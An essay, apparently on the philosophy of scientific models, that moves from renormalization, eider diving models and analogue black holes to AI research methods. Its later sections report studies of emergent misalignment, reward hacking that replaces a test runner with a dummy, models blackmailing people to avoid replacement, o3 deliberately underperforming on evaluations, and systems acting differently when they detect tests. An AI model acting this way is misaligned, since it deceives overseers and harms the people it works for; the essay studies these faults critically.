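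Their main example is a model of fluid flow in which point particles move in six directions on a hexagonal grid and turn by 60 degrees when they collide head-on. No real fluid is like this, but when averaged over many particles, the model's flow through a pipe has the right profile, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. Renormalization identifies three features that the model shares with real fluids: particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve momentum, and the system has the right kind of symmetry.

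In *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, Reutlinger (2016) replies that renormalization group explanations do rely on common features. He compares them with the usual explanation of why different gases obey the same law, which relies on the average kinetic energy of their molecules. Batterman had objected that dimension and symmetry aren't enough to produce the behaviour. Reutlinger answers that average kinetic energy isn't enough either, since the explanation of the gas law also needs the laws of mechanics and statistics.

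Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, adds that belonging to a universality class is itself a common feature. He also asks why the grid should explain the fluid and not the other way round, if they are connected only by belonging to the same class. He holds that a symmetry can explain a fluid's behaviour even if we don't explain why the fluid has that symmetry.

Travis McKenna defends Batterman and Rice in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. He argues that they want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one fluid, and that the grid doesn't explain that pattern. Without the renormalization argument, he writes, we couldn't tell whether the grid's match with a fluid was just a helpful coincidence. Mark Povich, in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018), doubts that renormalization can answer the three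 questions by itself.

Rodriguez distinguishes explaining why xenon has an exponent of about 0.33 from explaining why there is a class of systems that all have it. A physicist can explain the first by pointing out that xenon belongs to the class, but she needs renormalization to explain the second. Using the Ising model as evidence about xenon requires both explanations, because the common features connect xenon to the model's grid and renormalization justifies ignoring the molecules.

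If a causal factor is a feature whose change would change the outcome, then dimension and symmetry qualify. Magnets made of separate layers behave almost as if they were two-dimensional, and their exponent is close to that of the two-dimensional Ising model. When physicists modelled fluids with particles on a square grid, the flow came out wrong because a square has too little symmetry. Some philosophers call renormalization explanations noncausal, but Sullivan argues in *Universality caused* that their arguments fail.

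A physicist still needs evidence that her fluid belongs to the class. Without measuring β, she can check that the fluid is three-dimensional, that one number describes its order parameter and that its forces are short-range, though the range of the forces can be hard to establish. In 1990 Singh and Pitzer reported an exponent close to one half for a salt solution, and physicists wondered whether long-range electrical forces had put it in a different class. Later measurements of the same mixture supported the Ising value.

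Belonging to the same universality class as the target also justifies only some claims about it. Xenon and neon have the same critical exponents, but their critical temperatures differ by 246 degrees, and a physicist has to know about the atoms to predict those temperatures.

### Models that don't come apart

Rice has a more general objection. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019), he argues that the standard view rests on three assumptions: that we can separate a target's relevant features from its irrelevant ones, that we can separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, and that in a successful model the accurate parts match the relevant features. He thinks most of the best models distort their targets so thoroughly that we can't separate the models' accurate parts from their inaccurate ones. He calls these models holistic distortions.

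One of his cases is a model of eiders, ducks that dive for mussels at the edge of the Arctic sea ice. Dives yield the most net energy in the middle of the feeding period, when the current is slack, but the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end. Joel Heath and colleagues (2010) divided a tidal cycle of 372 minutes into single minutes. In each minute, a model duck could rest on the water, dive or climb onto the ice. The model tracked the duck's stomach contents and energy stores. The schedule that gained the most energy over the whole cycle matched the real ducks better than the schedules from models based only on the time available or only on the net energy from each dive. The ducks' timing made sense as a compromise between the energy used in diving, the time needed for digestion and the rhythm of the tide.

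To treat the best schedule as the one evolution would produce, biologists typically assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, offspring that are exact copies of their parents, and selection that never changes. Rice points out that these assumptions distort natural selection itself, which is supposed to be the difference-maker. Biologists can't remove them, because the mathematics depends on them.

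He is right that nobody could sort this model's assumptions into true and false ones and credit the result to the true ones. But Heath and colleagues estimated the costs and gains of diving from earlier observations, and took the current speeds from the ducks' environment. They also showed that the predicted schedule changes when digestion is left out of the model. Both facts support the claim that the timing of dives depends on digestion. The claim that natural selection produced the schedule has much less support, because ducks might end up with the same schedule by learning from experience.

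Rice's example from physics is the thermodynamic limit, in which a model has infinitely many particles. Mathematically, a perfectly sharp phase transition occurs only in this limit, so physicists seem to need a false assumption about the process they want to explain. But we can estimate how much the assumption distorts the outcome. In a sample 100 million atoms across, which is a few centimetres, the transition should be blurred over less than a trillionth of the critical temperature, which no thermometer could detect. The assumption may be indispensable to the calculation, but it is close enough to the truth for any claim an experimenter could test.

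According to Rice, holistically distorted models can still explain because many of their dependence relationships also hold in the target, although perhaps for very different reasons. He suggests that universality can link the model to its target. His account doesn't require the model to contain the target's mechanism, but it keeps a version of the sharing condition by requiring that changing a given feature have a similar effect in both systems.

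A modeller then needs a reason to think that these relationships match. Rice describes researchers who measured meltwater ponds on Arctic sea ice. When a small pond's area quadruples, its perimeter roughly doubles, as a circle's would. Above about 100 square metres, the ponds become so convoluted that the perimeter roughly quadruples too. The researchers found this change in data from hundreds of thousands of observed and modelled ponds. Rice takes the change to show that the ponds belong to a universality class with other systems, which justifies treating them with mathematics developed for those systems.

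This evidence is weaker than the evidence for fluids. Two systems can share a pattern for unrelated reasons, as Philadelphia and a checkerboard may. The measurements of the ponds also don't show which details are irrelevant, whereas renormalization does for xenon. Rice allows that a universality class might contain only one model and one target. In that case, a modeller who put them in the same class would just be asserting that they behave alike, which is what the modeller was trying to justify.

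### Useful falsehoods and keys

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin (2022) defends false models because their inaccuracy can help us see something that an accurate description would hide. She calls such models felicitous falsehoods. Strevens's view implies that scientists may ignore irrelevant details, but Elgin thinks they should ignore them.

Elgin discusses a model of a dripping tap. Just before a drop breaks off, its neck is so long and thin that physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The model shows why different liquids have the same shape at the moment of breaking. She argues that even if we could calculate every detail of every drop, we might never notice this common pattern. That is a good reason to use the simple model, but it isn't evidence that the pattern exists. For that, physicists need to know that gravity really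 has little effect near the break.

Elgin's other examples include biologists' models of infinite populations, which eliminate the effect of chance on how common a gene becomes. In an earlier book, she denied that such a model is an approximation, because no population is nearly infinite. But a large population can be close to the model in the effect of chance, even though it is not close in size. Suppose 60% of the copies of a gene are of one type. In a population of 50, chance typically changes that figure by about 5 percentage points in one generation, whereas in a population of a million it changes it by about 0.03 points. The change in the larger population is close enough to the model's value of zero for most claims about the gene.

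Roman Frigg and James Nguyen reply to Elgin that such models are false only if we read them literally. London might be 40 centimetres from Chicago on a world map, but the map isn't wrong, because its key converts each millimetre to ten miles, which puts the cities 4,000 miles apart. Frigg and Nguyen think a scientific model also comes with a key, though often an unstated one. The key for an infinite population converts "infinite" to "large enough for chance to be negligible". Read with its key, Schelling's checkerboard implies that fairly weak preferences can produce segregation, not that anyone lives on a grid. Nguyen develops this view in *It's not a game* (2019), where he argues that a toy model can represent its target accurately without being similar to it.

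This removes the appearance of paradox, and it suits the ship replica, whose key is the whole procedure for separating friction from waves. But a key determines only which claims about the target follow from the model, and those claims can still be false. A key that multiplied the replica's resistance by 10,111 would give the right answer for the one reading in the earlier example, but nobody would have reason to trust it at another speed. Froude's procedure is better because physicists know which forces act on both hulls and how those forces change with size. So a modeller who relies on a key still needs the same evidence about shared factors and closeness, but to justify the key.

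### Black holes in the laboratory

Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes emit faint thermal radiation. The radiation from a black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The background radiation that fills space is far warmer, at 2.7 degrees, so astronomers have little hope of detecting the black hole's radiation.

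In 1981 William Unruh found a possible substitute. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves beyond a certain point can't travel back upstream, much as light can't escape from a black hole. The waves in the fluid obey an equation of the same form as the one for waves near a black hole. In both cases, the predicted temperature is

T = ħκ/(2πk)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is the Boltzmann constant. In the fluid, κ measures how steeply the flow speed rises relative to the speed of sound at the point of no return. For a black hole, κ depends on the strength of gravity at that point, and is about 50,000 per second if the black hole has the Sun's mass. In 2019 Jeff Steinhauer's group reported thermal sound from a flowing cloud of ultracold rubidium atoms at about 0.35 billionths of a degree, which corresponds to a κ of about 290 per second and agrees with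 the prediction.

The cloud and a black hole share a point of no return and the form of a wave equation, but not gravity or whatever space and time are like at the smallest distances. The second difference matters because Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves far shorter than any that physicists trust their theories to describe. A fluid has a similar problem because the equation for sound fails at the spacing of the atoms, but physicists know what replaces it there.

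Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017) that such experiments can nevertheless confirm Hawking's prediction. They rely on both the matching equations and calculations by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, which suggest that the radiation persists under many changes in how very short waves behave. If the radiation is universal in this sense, its presence in a fluid is evidence about black holes.

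Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich replied in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2021) that this argument is circular. It assumes the point in doubt, that black holes belong to the same class as the fluid, so that Hawking's equations describe them well enough.

A calculation shows how far the charge goes. Suppose a physicist gives some probability to the cloud and black holes being alike in whatever matters to the radiation. If they are alike, either both radiate or neither does. If they aren't, she gives black holes a probability of 0.5 of radiating, whatever the cloud does:

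```
Chance they    Chance the        Chance black holes radiate
are alike      cloud radiates    Before       After the experiment
0.5            0.6               0.55         0.75
0.1            0.6               0.51         0.55
0.5            0.99              0.745        0.75
```

If she has independent reasons for the first number, the experiment can raise her confidence, so the inference isn't circular. But the experiment itself doesn't provide those reasons. And if she was already almost sure that the cloud would radiate, because she knows the physics of cold atoms, she learns hardly anything new about black holes from the experiment. Almost all of her confidence then comes from the theoretical argument that the cloud and black holes are alike.

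That argument is weaker than the one for fluids at their critical points. Physicists have measured the critical exponents of many real fluids and magnets, and one theory explains both why details don't matter and which systems belong to the same class. Sean Gryb, Patricia Palacios and Thébault compared the two cases and found that the arguments about Hawking radiation lack this combination. Thermal sound in several different kinds of fluid would be further evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a fluid's details. It would be much weaker evidence about black holes, since all those fluids are made of atoms that move through ordinary space.

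Fluids near their critical points show that a model need not share its target's parts or mechanism, but they still satisfy the two conditions at the level of dimension and symmetry. Learning about black holes from cold atoms depends on the same conditions, and nobody yet knows whether black holes meet them. Ptolemy's astronomy is a better counterexample. Its circles upon circles correspond to no real cause, but an ancient astronomer could reasonably use them to predict where Mars would be next month. Like the hospital that predicts diabetes, he could rely on past success in similar cases, whatever the causes.

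## Small or purpose-built AI systems as models of larger ones

AI researchers often study one AI system to learn about another. Large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, cost too much to retrain hundreds of times, so researchers experiment on small ones. They also train language models to lie or cheat, to understand such faults before they appear in widely used systems. The target is a larger system in the first case and a more ordinarily trained one in the second.

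Small or purpose-built AI systems have an advantage over most idealized models because they are the same kind of thing as the larger systems they represent. A small language model, for example, runs much the same code as a large one and may have learned from the same text. A researcher still has to show which of these shared features produce the behaviour she is studying, and whether the remaining differences would change it.

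At least five factors could matter:

- Architecture, the way a network's parts are arranged. Published designs show whether two systems share it. To find out whether it matters, a researcher can train the same fault into networks with different designs.
- Training data. She can compare the two systems' data if both developers publish them, and can test their importance by replacing the data while keeping everything else fixed.
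- Training method. Supervised fine-tuning continues a network's training on examples of the output that the trainer wants. Reinforcement learning lets the network produce its own outputs and strengthens those that score well. Training copies of one network both ways shows whether they end up behaving alike.
- Scale, especially the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The best evidence comes from repeating an experiment on networks of many sizes.
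- The origin of the fault. Someone may have trained the network to show it, or it may be a side effect of training for something else. Copies saved during training can show when the fault appeared and what the network was learning at the time.

Outsiders often can't check these factors in the target system. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce a finding by the AI company Anthropic without access to its system's parameters or training details. They used open systems, including Olmo 3, whose developers publish their data and intermediate versions from every stage. Experiments on Olmo can show which factors matter in Olmo, but not what those factors are like in a commercial system.

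### Scaling laws

Developers come closest to measuring closeness with a quantity called loss. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. When developers train larger and larger networks on enough text, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

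L(N) = E + A/N^α

N is the number of parameters, and E, A and α are constants that the developer fits to the results from small networks. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the network became.

Suppose a developer trains three small networks and wants to predict the loss of one with 100 billion parameters:

```
Parameters      Loss     Fall from previous size
10 million      3.40
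100 million     2.60     0.80
1 billion       2.20     0.40
10 billion      2.00     0.20   (predicted)
100 billion     1.90     0.10   (predicted)
```

The fall halves with each tenfold increase in size, so α equals log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. The falls beyond 1 billion parameters would add up to 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + … = 0.40, so E is 1.80 and A is about 205. If the developer trains the large network and its loss is 1.91, her prediction is off by 0.01, while the loss of her largest small network differs from the large network's by 0.29.

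As with the ship replica, she needs only a reliable rule for getting from one value to the other. But fitting a curve to three points doesn't show why the pattern should continue. Small measurement errors also grow when she extrapolates. If she had measured the third loss as 2.22 instead of 2.20, the same method would have predicted about 1.95 for the large network, turning an error of 0.02 into one of 0.05.

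### Why loss doesn't predict particular behaviours

Even a perfect prediction of loss may reveal little about a particular behaviour, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a network gives the right word a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9 in one context in a million. Its loss rises by less than 0.00001, even if that context is a question about how much medicine to give a child.

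Some abilities also change much faster than loss. A network that gets each step of a task right 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, will complete a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the task about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. A developer could predict this jump from the success rate per step and the number of steps, but she can't work out either from the loss.

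A fault called emergent misalignment shows how misleading small systems can be as models of larger ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The resulting system's answers to unrelated questions included statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked to display the effect, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

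Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open systems with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, and compared how the copies completed 240 sentences. Only two systems, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were clearly more misaligned after insecure code in each of two training runs. The smallest showed almost no difference. Schreiber and Goldstein also discuss an earlier study of systems with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger systems were, if anything, less misaligned, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Anyone who extended that trend to larger systems would have wrongly predicted that misalignment keeps falling with size.

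The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 across 13 systems and depended heavily on the few largest. That is too little evidence for a scaling law of misalignment. The apparent size threshold also changes with the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 systems on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned.

They also found that a network could learn its task well before it became misaligned. In one run, the largest system had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no detectable misalignment, which appeared later in training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary, because none of its attempts to vary the learning schedule found a strong run with better general alignment and an equally low loss on the training examples. Learning the task and becoming misaligned may therefore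 be hard to separate in some kinds of fine-tuning. But even there, loss on the training examples is a different quantity from the loss on general text that scaling laws predict.

Researchers can sometimes forecast a behaviour by modelling it directly. For example, reinforcement learning on coding problems may reward a network for making a program quit before the tests can run, which is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 training runs and finds that the onset of detectable hacking depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the network's initial tendency to hack. A simulator of the behaviour predicted the onset better than five real runs with the same recipe did. The runs all used coding tasks, so researchers would have to build and test another simulator to forecast a different behaviour, such as lying.

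### Model organisms

Biologists call a species a model organism when they study it to learn about other species. Mendel worked with peas because he could control which plants he crossed and count the results, and medical researchers can test a drug on mice before risking it on people. In AI research, a model organism is a system that researchers deliberately build to show a failure so that they can study that failure.

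For one of these, researchers trained a language model to exploit biases in a reward model (the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning) and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the system. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that others could test their own methods for finding hidden faults.

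Purpose-built systems are attractive mainly because they give researchers control. The builders know what the fault is, so they can tell whether an investigator has found it, and they can compare the system with a copy that lacks it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms for this reason, explaining that when misalignment occurs naturally, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

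The drawback is that a built fault may work differently from one that arises by itself, so a remedy that removes the first may leave the second untouched. Toxicologists could compare liver enzymes to decide whether rats or mice were the better guide to aflatoxin in humans, but AI researchers are often interested in dangerous systems that don't exist yet, so they have no target to examine. Golechha and colleagues, who point out this problem, suggest giving a model organism its fault through a process that could plausibly produce the same fault in the target, because similar training should lead to roughly similar internal representations. This is a sensible way to choose a model organism, but the assumption that similar training leads to similar representations needs evidence.

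### From implanted faults to emergent ones

Researchers trained the fault directly into the model organism used for auditing. Emergent misalignment is closer to an ordinary accident, because Betley and colleagues trained a model only to write insecure code, and broader misalignment followed. But their data were unusual, since few developers would fine-tune a system on nothing but such code.

Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that different data could produce emergent misalignment in networks with as few as half a billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. Work of this kind makes the fault much cheaper to study, but the models are further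 from the target system in scale and no closer to it in the other factors.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic made the training method and tasks more like those used for real systems by using reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's production training. Systems that learned to reward hack there also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned, although nobody had trained them to do these things. However, the researchers had told the systems about possible hacks, either in a prompt or through synthetic articles and blog posts added to the training text.

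Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open systems of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They got reward hacking fairly consistently, but misalignment much less consistently. The misalignment rate, averaged over six tests, never exceeded about 15%. Much of it came from one test, in which the system works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The most misaligned system framed the colleague 71% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of the questions from Betley's work. Whether it counts as broadly misaligned therefore depends a good deal on the choice of test.

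In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) removed the advance information about hacks and trained two open systems, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied coding tasks where they had to find the hacks themselves. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both systems came to hack frequently, and they also hacked in some environments they had not seen before. But their scores on Anthropic's six tests of broader misalignment stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test that it had also failed before training.

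Both systems did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov used supervised fine-tuning, so they were capable of the fault, and the way they learned to misbehave seems to have made the difference. It isn't clear which part of the training was responsible. Their experiment left out the documents used in Anthropic's, but it also used different systems and tasks, and they acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak. To isolate the effect of the documents, someone would have to train copies of one system on the same tasks with and without them. One commenter on their post claims that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment through reward hacking also failed and went unpublished. If so, the published successes make the effect look more common than it is.

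### Whether remedies carry over

Stopping training early can prevent emergent misalignment, but not for all training data. Of the seven runs on insecure code that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it in five by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of what the system had learned about the task. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much sooner, and they could never avoid it at that level of performance. The same remedy did not work for both datasets, even though fine-tuning caused a narrow fault to spread in both cases.

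A remedy can also appear to work because the tests don't resemble the training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to write its answers in a format used for computer code. A similar experiment used recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. The resulting system gave no misaligned replies to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

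A system trained on insecure code also still had this hidden fault after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations. These results come from purpose-built systems, but dilution is probably a factor in ordinary training too, where any bad examples would normally be a small part of a much larger collection. Developers therefore have good reason to test for misalignment in contexts that resemble the suspect data.

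Results for inoculation prompting are less consistent. In this method, the trainer tells the system during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that learning the behaviour doesn't also teach the system to be bad in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it prevented broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same in an open system with 70 billion parameters, but they note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that in supervised fine-tuning the inoculation prompt could become a trigger for misalignment, as could prompts that resembled it or meant the opposite.

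Jose and Stastny also tried delivering the same message through about 56,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses, and the system appeared to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than systems that had learned to hack without the documents or inoculation. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those systems. A researcher who had tested only the system's stated beliefs would have expected the remedy to work.

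The same method did succeed when the documents linked reward hacking to ethical views it had no previous connection with. Jose and Stastny suggest that it is easier to give a system a new association than to override an old one. This could be a serious problem for model organisms with arbitrary implanted faults, because those faults may be easy to add and remove because they don't conflict with anything the system learned earlier.

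### Whether detectors carry over

Researchers also use model organisms to test tools for finding faults in a network's internal activity. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, checked whether the way an organism is built affects these tests. They made 61 organisms from two networks with about a billion parameters each. The faults were harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the organisms showed the quirk about equally often.

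The tools still did much better on some organisms than on others. The most realistic training method added the quirk to the data from a normal stage of a system's development instead of training it in afterwards, and quirks added this way were often among the hardest to find. The researchers also trained new networks on the organisms' answers. One tool, a language model that answers questions about another network's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but 16.3% in the new networks.

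This is strong evidence that a tool that works on one organism may not work on another, even when both have the same visible fault. It also suggests that the usual ways of building organisms leave traces that make detection easier. Because the networks were small and the quirks harmless, it doesn't show how well the tools would work on a dangerous fault in a large system.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose measuring some of this damage by comparing an organism with the network it came from on general knowledge, conversation quality, reasoning style and internal activity. On each measure, a score of 1 means no detectable difference. In one collection of organisms, each trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car, conversation quality had fallen to 0.86 and naturalness of reasoning to 0.47. Training on pairs of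 better and worse answers repaired much of the damage. Moving an organism's parameters part of the way back towards their original values also preserves more of its abilities, but may weaken the fault.

These scores measure how close an organism is to a healthy network, but the target is a network that developed a fault in ordinary training, and it might also differ from a healthy one in the respects they measure. A high score therefore rules out some obvious artefacts but doesn't show that the organism resembles the target. The scores also complicate the idea that realistic organisms are harder to inspect. Szablewski and colleagues had usually found less success with organisms whose quirk came from more realistic training. But when Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection, one tool tended to work better on those that had kept more of their original abilities.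 Preserving a network's abilities and giving it a fault realistically are different kinds of closeness, and they can affect a detector differently.

Research on lying provides some evidence about whether findings from artificial faults transfer to less artificial ones. In many experiments, researchers instruct a language model to deceive, but the greater worry is a system that deceives without instructions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) warns that the two may differ substantially. In one of its data sets, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may not have been deceptive, because the system answered correctly despite an instruction to lie.

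Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds in a system with 70 billion parameters. He trained simple classifiers on its internal activity and tested them on spontaneous deception, which he elicited by giving the system an incentive but no instruction to deceive:

```
                                   Trained on     Trained on
                                   instructed     spontaneous
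                                   deception      deception
Telling honesty from deception     89%            93%
Recognizing fabrications           16%            93%
Recognizing omissions              39%            77%
```

A detector built on instructed deception thus did nearly as well at noticing that something was wrong, but failed to identify the kind of deception. Whether it carried over depends on which of these two abilities a user wants to claim for it. In the other direction, classifiers trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate at telling instructed deception from honesty. Luikham tested only one system, and another language model wrote the scenarios, so the scenarios may not resemble the situations in which people use the system.

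Nobody trained that system to deceive in the experiment, so its spontaneous deception is closer to a natural fault than the *Lottery* quirks are. A more direct test would start with a fault that arose in the ordinary training of a system in use, confirm it independently, and then try a detector or remedy developed on built organisms. Without such a test, a detector's failures on organisms are more informative than its successes. If built faults are usually easier to find, a detector that misses them will probably miss natural ones too, but one that finds them may be responding to traces of how they were built. A more capable target may also be able to tell that it is being tested, and better organisms alone won't solve that problem.

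## Sandboxed tests as models of AI deployment

A developer who wants to know how an AI system will behave can often test the system itself instead of a smaller or purpose-built one. The developer can't test its future use, so they build a sandbox, a restricted environment that models the conditions in which people will use the system. A sandbox might contain an invented company with an invented inbox, or a copied shopping site that ships no orders.

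Architecture, training and scale are then the same in the test and in deployment, which removes most of the doubts about small and purpose-built systems. But behaviour also depends on the surroundings, and these can differ in at least six ways:

- Tasks. Test tasks usually have answers that a program can check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass a standard coding test.
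- Tools. A sandbox may lack a tool that the system would have in deployment, or another language model may make up the tool's replies. Adding missing tools often raises scores by more than 10%.
- Users. Another language model often plays the user, and it makes mistakes that a real customer wouldn't.
- Length of use. Systems in cybersecurity tests keep improving as testers let them process more text, so a short test can understate what a patient user could get out of them.
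- Stakes. If a system refunds a sandbox customer twice the right amount, nobody loses money.
- Signs of a test. Something in the sandbox may indicate that it is one.

A sandboxed test can differ from deployment in its tasks, tools, users, length and stakes. A tester can treat these differences much as an engineer treats drag, by asking how much each would change the outcome and varying those that matter. The differences can make a test overstate or understate a system's performance. Kirgis and colleagues found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks of a test based on airline customer service made it understate by nearly 50% how consistently the best systems succeeded. Signs that the system is being tested need separate treatment, because the system can change its behavior in response to them.

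### Systems that respond to the test

A steel ball falls the same way whether or not anyone is timing it. But the text a language model takes in may include whatever distinguishes the sandbox from deployment, so the model's behaviour can depend on that difference even if the difference has nothing to do with the task.

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during the tests. Engineers designed the software to do this, but a language model could develop a similar habit without anyone intending it. If its training rewarded caution mainly in conversations that looked like tests, it may be less cautious in other conversations.

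Inferring deployment behaviour from a test requires assuming that the system follows the same policy (a rule for choosing actions), or a sufficiently similar one, in both settings. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, calls this a stationarity assumption. It may be false if the system can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A perfect test record is then equally consistent with a system that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when tested, and more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

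Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far apart the two settings can be:

gap ≤ B√(2I)

The gap is the difference between the average harm in tests and in deployment, and B is the greatest harm that one action can do. I is the mutual information between the setting (test or deployment) and everything the system observes, which measures how much the system could learn from its observations about whether it is being tested. If tests and deployment look exactly alike to the system, I and the gap are both zero.

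Suppose that tests and real uses are equally common, and that a cue appears in 62% of tests and 38% of real uses. A system that misbehaved whenever the cue was missing would fail in 38% of tests and 62% of real uses, a gap of 24 percentage points. I is about 0.029, and with B set to 1 the formula also gives 0.24. If the cue appeared in 90% of tests and 10% of real uses, the gap could reach 80 points, and the formula's upper limit would be 86.

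The formula describes the worst case, and a system that ignores the cue has no gap, however obvious the cue is. Santos-Grueiro also concedes that nobody can generally calculate I for long interactions. His definitions allow the harm of an action to depend on the setting, but the limit follows only if the same action is equally harmful in both settings. For example, a system that can't tell a sandbox from a real bank might delete a database in each, which would do a great deal of damage in the bank and none in the sandbox. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring each action as though it had been real.

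One possible remedy is to train a system so that information about the setting is harder to extract from its internal activity. Santos-Grueiro tried this on two open language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after giving them faults that depended on a cue. One fault was agreeing with a false claim when the user believed the Earth was flat, and another was writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. He checked the training with a probe, a small classifier for detecting the cue in the network's activity.

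The training could suppress the faults without measurably reducing the models' performance, but the probe did not reliably show when it had done so. In one run, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance while the model still agreed with the false claim every time, and the model stopped agreeing only under much stronger training. With the insecure code, the fault could disappear while the probe still detected the cue. A tester who relied on the probe alone could therefore miss a fault that remained or report one that was gone.

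### Behaviour when the system says it is being tested

Direct evidence shows that the distinction matters for current systems. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes simulated companies that gave language models harmless business goals, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails without approval. The researchers then arranged for a newer version to replace the model, or for the company to change direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer in the study sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

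In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. It blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

These statements weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. A line of reasoning that treats the emails as genuine might lead the model both to call the situation real and to blackmail. What a model writes about its situation may also be a poor guide to what causes its behaviour. But the difference is too large to ignore when choosing which rate to apply to deployment. If the model had called the situation real in half of the runs, the overall blackmail rate would have been about 31%, which doesn't match the rate in either kind of run.

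The experiment is good evidence that such systems can blackmail people when they have a motive and no better option. It is much weaker evidence for any estimate of how often they will do so in real offices, because the researchers deliberately chose a scenario without the other options that usually exist there.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in September 2025 when they tested a remedy. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. They found causal evidence that awareness of being evaluated reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them,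 so they could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

Evaluation awareness can also make a system look less able than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite an example from the same study in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. A tester who recorded only the final answers would have missed the second case and might have mistaken the wrong answers in the first for ignorance. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want testers to read the full record of what a system did, though this works only to the extent that the record contains the relevant reasoning.

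### Comparing tests with real use

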